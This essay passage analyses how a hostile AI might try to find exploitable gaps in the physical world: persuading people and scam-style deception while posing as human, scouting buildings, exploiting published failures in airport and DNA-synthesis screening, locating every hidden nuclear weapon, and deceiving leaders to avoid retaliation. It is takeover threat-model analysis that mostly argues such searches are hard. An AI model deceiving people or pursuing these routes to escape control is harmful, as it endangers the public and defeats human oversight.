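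Suppose an attacker needs to persuade only one person, can approach as many as it likes, and succeeds at these rates. The AI would get about one refusal for every success, while a human would get two or three. If each refusal had a one-in-ten chance of getting the attacker stopped, the AI would eventually succeed 90% of the time and a human 76% to 84% of the time. If the chance were one in two, the AI would succeed 65% of the time and a human 39% to 51%. Better persuasion therefore matters more when people are more likely to report the approaches they refuse.

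These figures probably overstate an attacker's chances, because people risk nothing by changing their opinion about government policy. A laboratory technician who gives a stranger dangerous material may lose her job or go to prison. She may also have been trained to recognize such requests.

Scams are a closer comparison. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people chatted with an AI partner and a human one, and compliance with the partner's requests was 46% for the AI and 18% for the human. According to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), the chats lasted a week, and popular safety filters flagged none of the AI's conversations. Some participants briefly doubted their AI partner, but 20 of 22 identified it only after the researchers told them that one partner was an AI. Although the study was small, it suggests that a week of contact may raise no alarm.

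Even people who are suspicious don't always refuse. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people went along with scam phone calls while saying they had doubts.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI pretending to be human may therefore lose much of its advantage, at least with today's methods of persuasion.

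An AI can learn what usually persuades people by practicing on millions of ordinary conversations, but it can't make a copy of a particular official that includes last night's argument with her husband or a promise she made to a colleague. Unlike a server, a person who has given in can also reconsider and call the police the next day.

### Watching a building

Someone who plans to attack a building usually has to go and look at it. The criminologist Brent Smith and his colleagues studied terrorists in the United States for the National Institute of Justice and found that 44% lived within 30 miles of their targets. Much of their preparation also took place nearby, where police and neighbors could notice it.

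In *Building on Clues* (2010), Kevin Strom and colleagues examined 86 terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. More than 80% of the failed plots were discovered through observations by police or members of the public. The figure leaves out plots that succeeded, so it doesn't show what share of all plots observers notice.

Sometimes attackers leave a trace but nobody looks at it in time. Three of the four men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005 had made a practice trip nine days earlier. Cameras recorded them, but police found the footage only after the attack, which killed 52 people. In other cases people notice warning signs but don't tell the police. An FBI study of 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013 found that each had shown an average of four or five worrying behaviors that others noticed. Someone had told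 the police in only 41% of cases.

Rehearsing on a replica avoids some of this exposure. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan, American forces practiced on a full-size model of the compound. The model had wire fencing where the real compound had solid walls. During the raid, the walls disturbed the air beneath one helicopter, and it crash-landed. The raid still succeeded, but even with months of surveillance and the resources of a superpower, the planners weren't certain that bin Laden was there.

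A hostile AI would have to hire people or control robots to visit a building, and anyone it hired could tell others about the job. It might avoid the visit by breaking into the building's cameras, which would turn the physical search back into a digital one. This would work best against modern sites with many connected systems, and would reveal much less about a site where guards patrol on foot and keep a paper logbook.

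### Gaps that anyone can read about

If somebody has already found and published a gap, the attacker doesn't have to search for it. Inspectors, auditors and journalists regularly test physical safeguards and report the failures so that the people responsible will fix them. In 2015, for example, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried banned items through American airport security in 67 of 70 tests.

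Audits of *gene synthesis*, the business of making DNA to order, have produced similar results. Many suppliers screen orders for material that could help customers make a biological weapon. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them material that screening should have caught, in a test approved by the FBI.

When 95% of routes are open, an attacker hardly needs to search. Even if every refusal led to an arrest, an attacker that picked a supplier at random would succeed 95% of the time. The problem in such a case is worse than the weakest-link argument implies, because most of the links are weak.

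But getting an order through is only one stage of a much longer plan. The remaining stages involve skilled laboratory work with living material, which takes time and which nobody can fully rehearse on a computer. The buyer also can't learn from a delivered parcel whether those later stages will work. In the earlier plan of five searches that each succeed half the time, making one of them certain raises the overall chance of success only from 3% to 6%.

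Publication also gives defenders a reason to act. After the airport tests, the US government ordered new training and procedures. In 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software had missed many potentially dangerous designs made with AI tools. Before publishing, they worked with the software's developers on an update, and the updated programs flagged about 97% of the designs most likely to work. They also restricted access to details that could have helped an attacker. An AI that relies on an old audit may therefore find the gap closed, although the 2024 result shows how widespread a gap can be before anyone checks.

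Other gaps go unreported until somebody uses them. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the United States stores much of its weapons-grade uranium. The Department of Energy's inspector general later found that an important camera had been broken for about six months. The alarm system gave frequent false alarms, and guards who heard the intruders hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work.

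The activists could not have known that the camera was broken. An attacker that studied only Y-12's reputation would have expected excellent security and might have gone elsewhere. As with the engineer's disconnected sensor, an attacker could have discovered the broken camera only from the repair list or from somebody at the fence.

### Weapons that an attacker must all find

Nuclear-armed countries hide some of their weapons so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a surprise attack. Britain, for example, has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at sea since 1969. An attacker that wants to disarm such a country has to find every weapon, rather than just one undefended route, because the defender could still retaliate if a single weapon survived.

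If an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each weapon, its chance of destroying them all falls quickly as the number of weapons grows.

| Chance for each submarine or launcher | All of 10 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities, so even a 90% chance of complete success may be far too low.

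An attacker can locate every target it knows of and still not know whether there are others. President Kennedy faced this problem during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. General Maxwell Taylor told him that an air strike could destroy at best 90% of the *known* Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had also brought nearly 100 smaller nuclear warheads to the island for battlefield use, which the Americans learned of only decades later.

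It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a strike has worked. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired conventional missiles from trucks that moved around the desert. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of these launchers, but the US Air Force's own survey of the war couldn't confirm that they had destroyed any. Many of the targets were probably decoys or ordinary vehicles.

Sensors have improved a great deal since then. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that this improvement, along with more accurate weapons, is making nuclear forces much harder to hide. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2015) show that the United States tracked Soviet submarines during the Cold War better than most scholars had believed. It did much of this tracking by listening from a distance, so the search may attract little attention.

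Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to give any government the near certainty it would need before attacking. They pointed out that defenders can use AI too, for instance to improve their decoys. A government also can't rehearse a strike on every hidden weapon at once under real conditions.

The table's assumption of independence may overstate the defender's chances. If a superintelligence invented a detection method that worked on one submarine, the method would probably work on all of them. Suppose it has a 90% chance of working on every submarine and otherwise fails completely. The attacker's chance of finding them all is then 90%, whether there are ten or a hundred. The attacker could test the method quietly on submarines whose positions it already knew, but those might be the easiest to find.

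A hostile AI might not need to find weapons such as those on submarines, because they threaten it only if someone knows what to target and is willing to order the attack. If the AI ran on computers in many countries, there might be no clear target, and if leaders still trusted it, they might not give the order. The AI would then need a way to keep a few leaders from recognizing the threat, and one failed attempt to deceive them could alert them to it.
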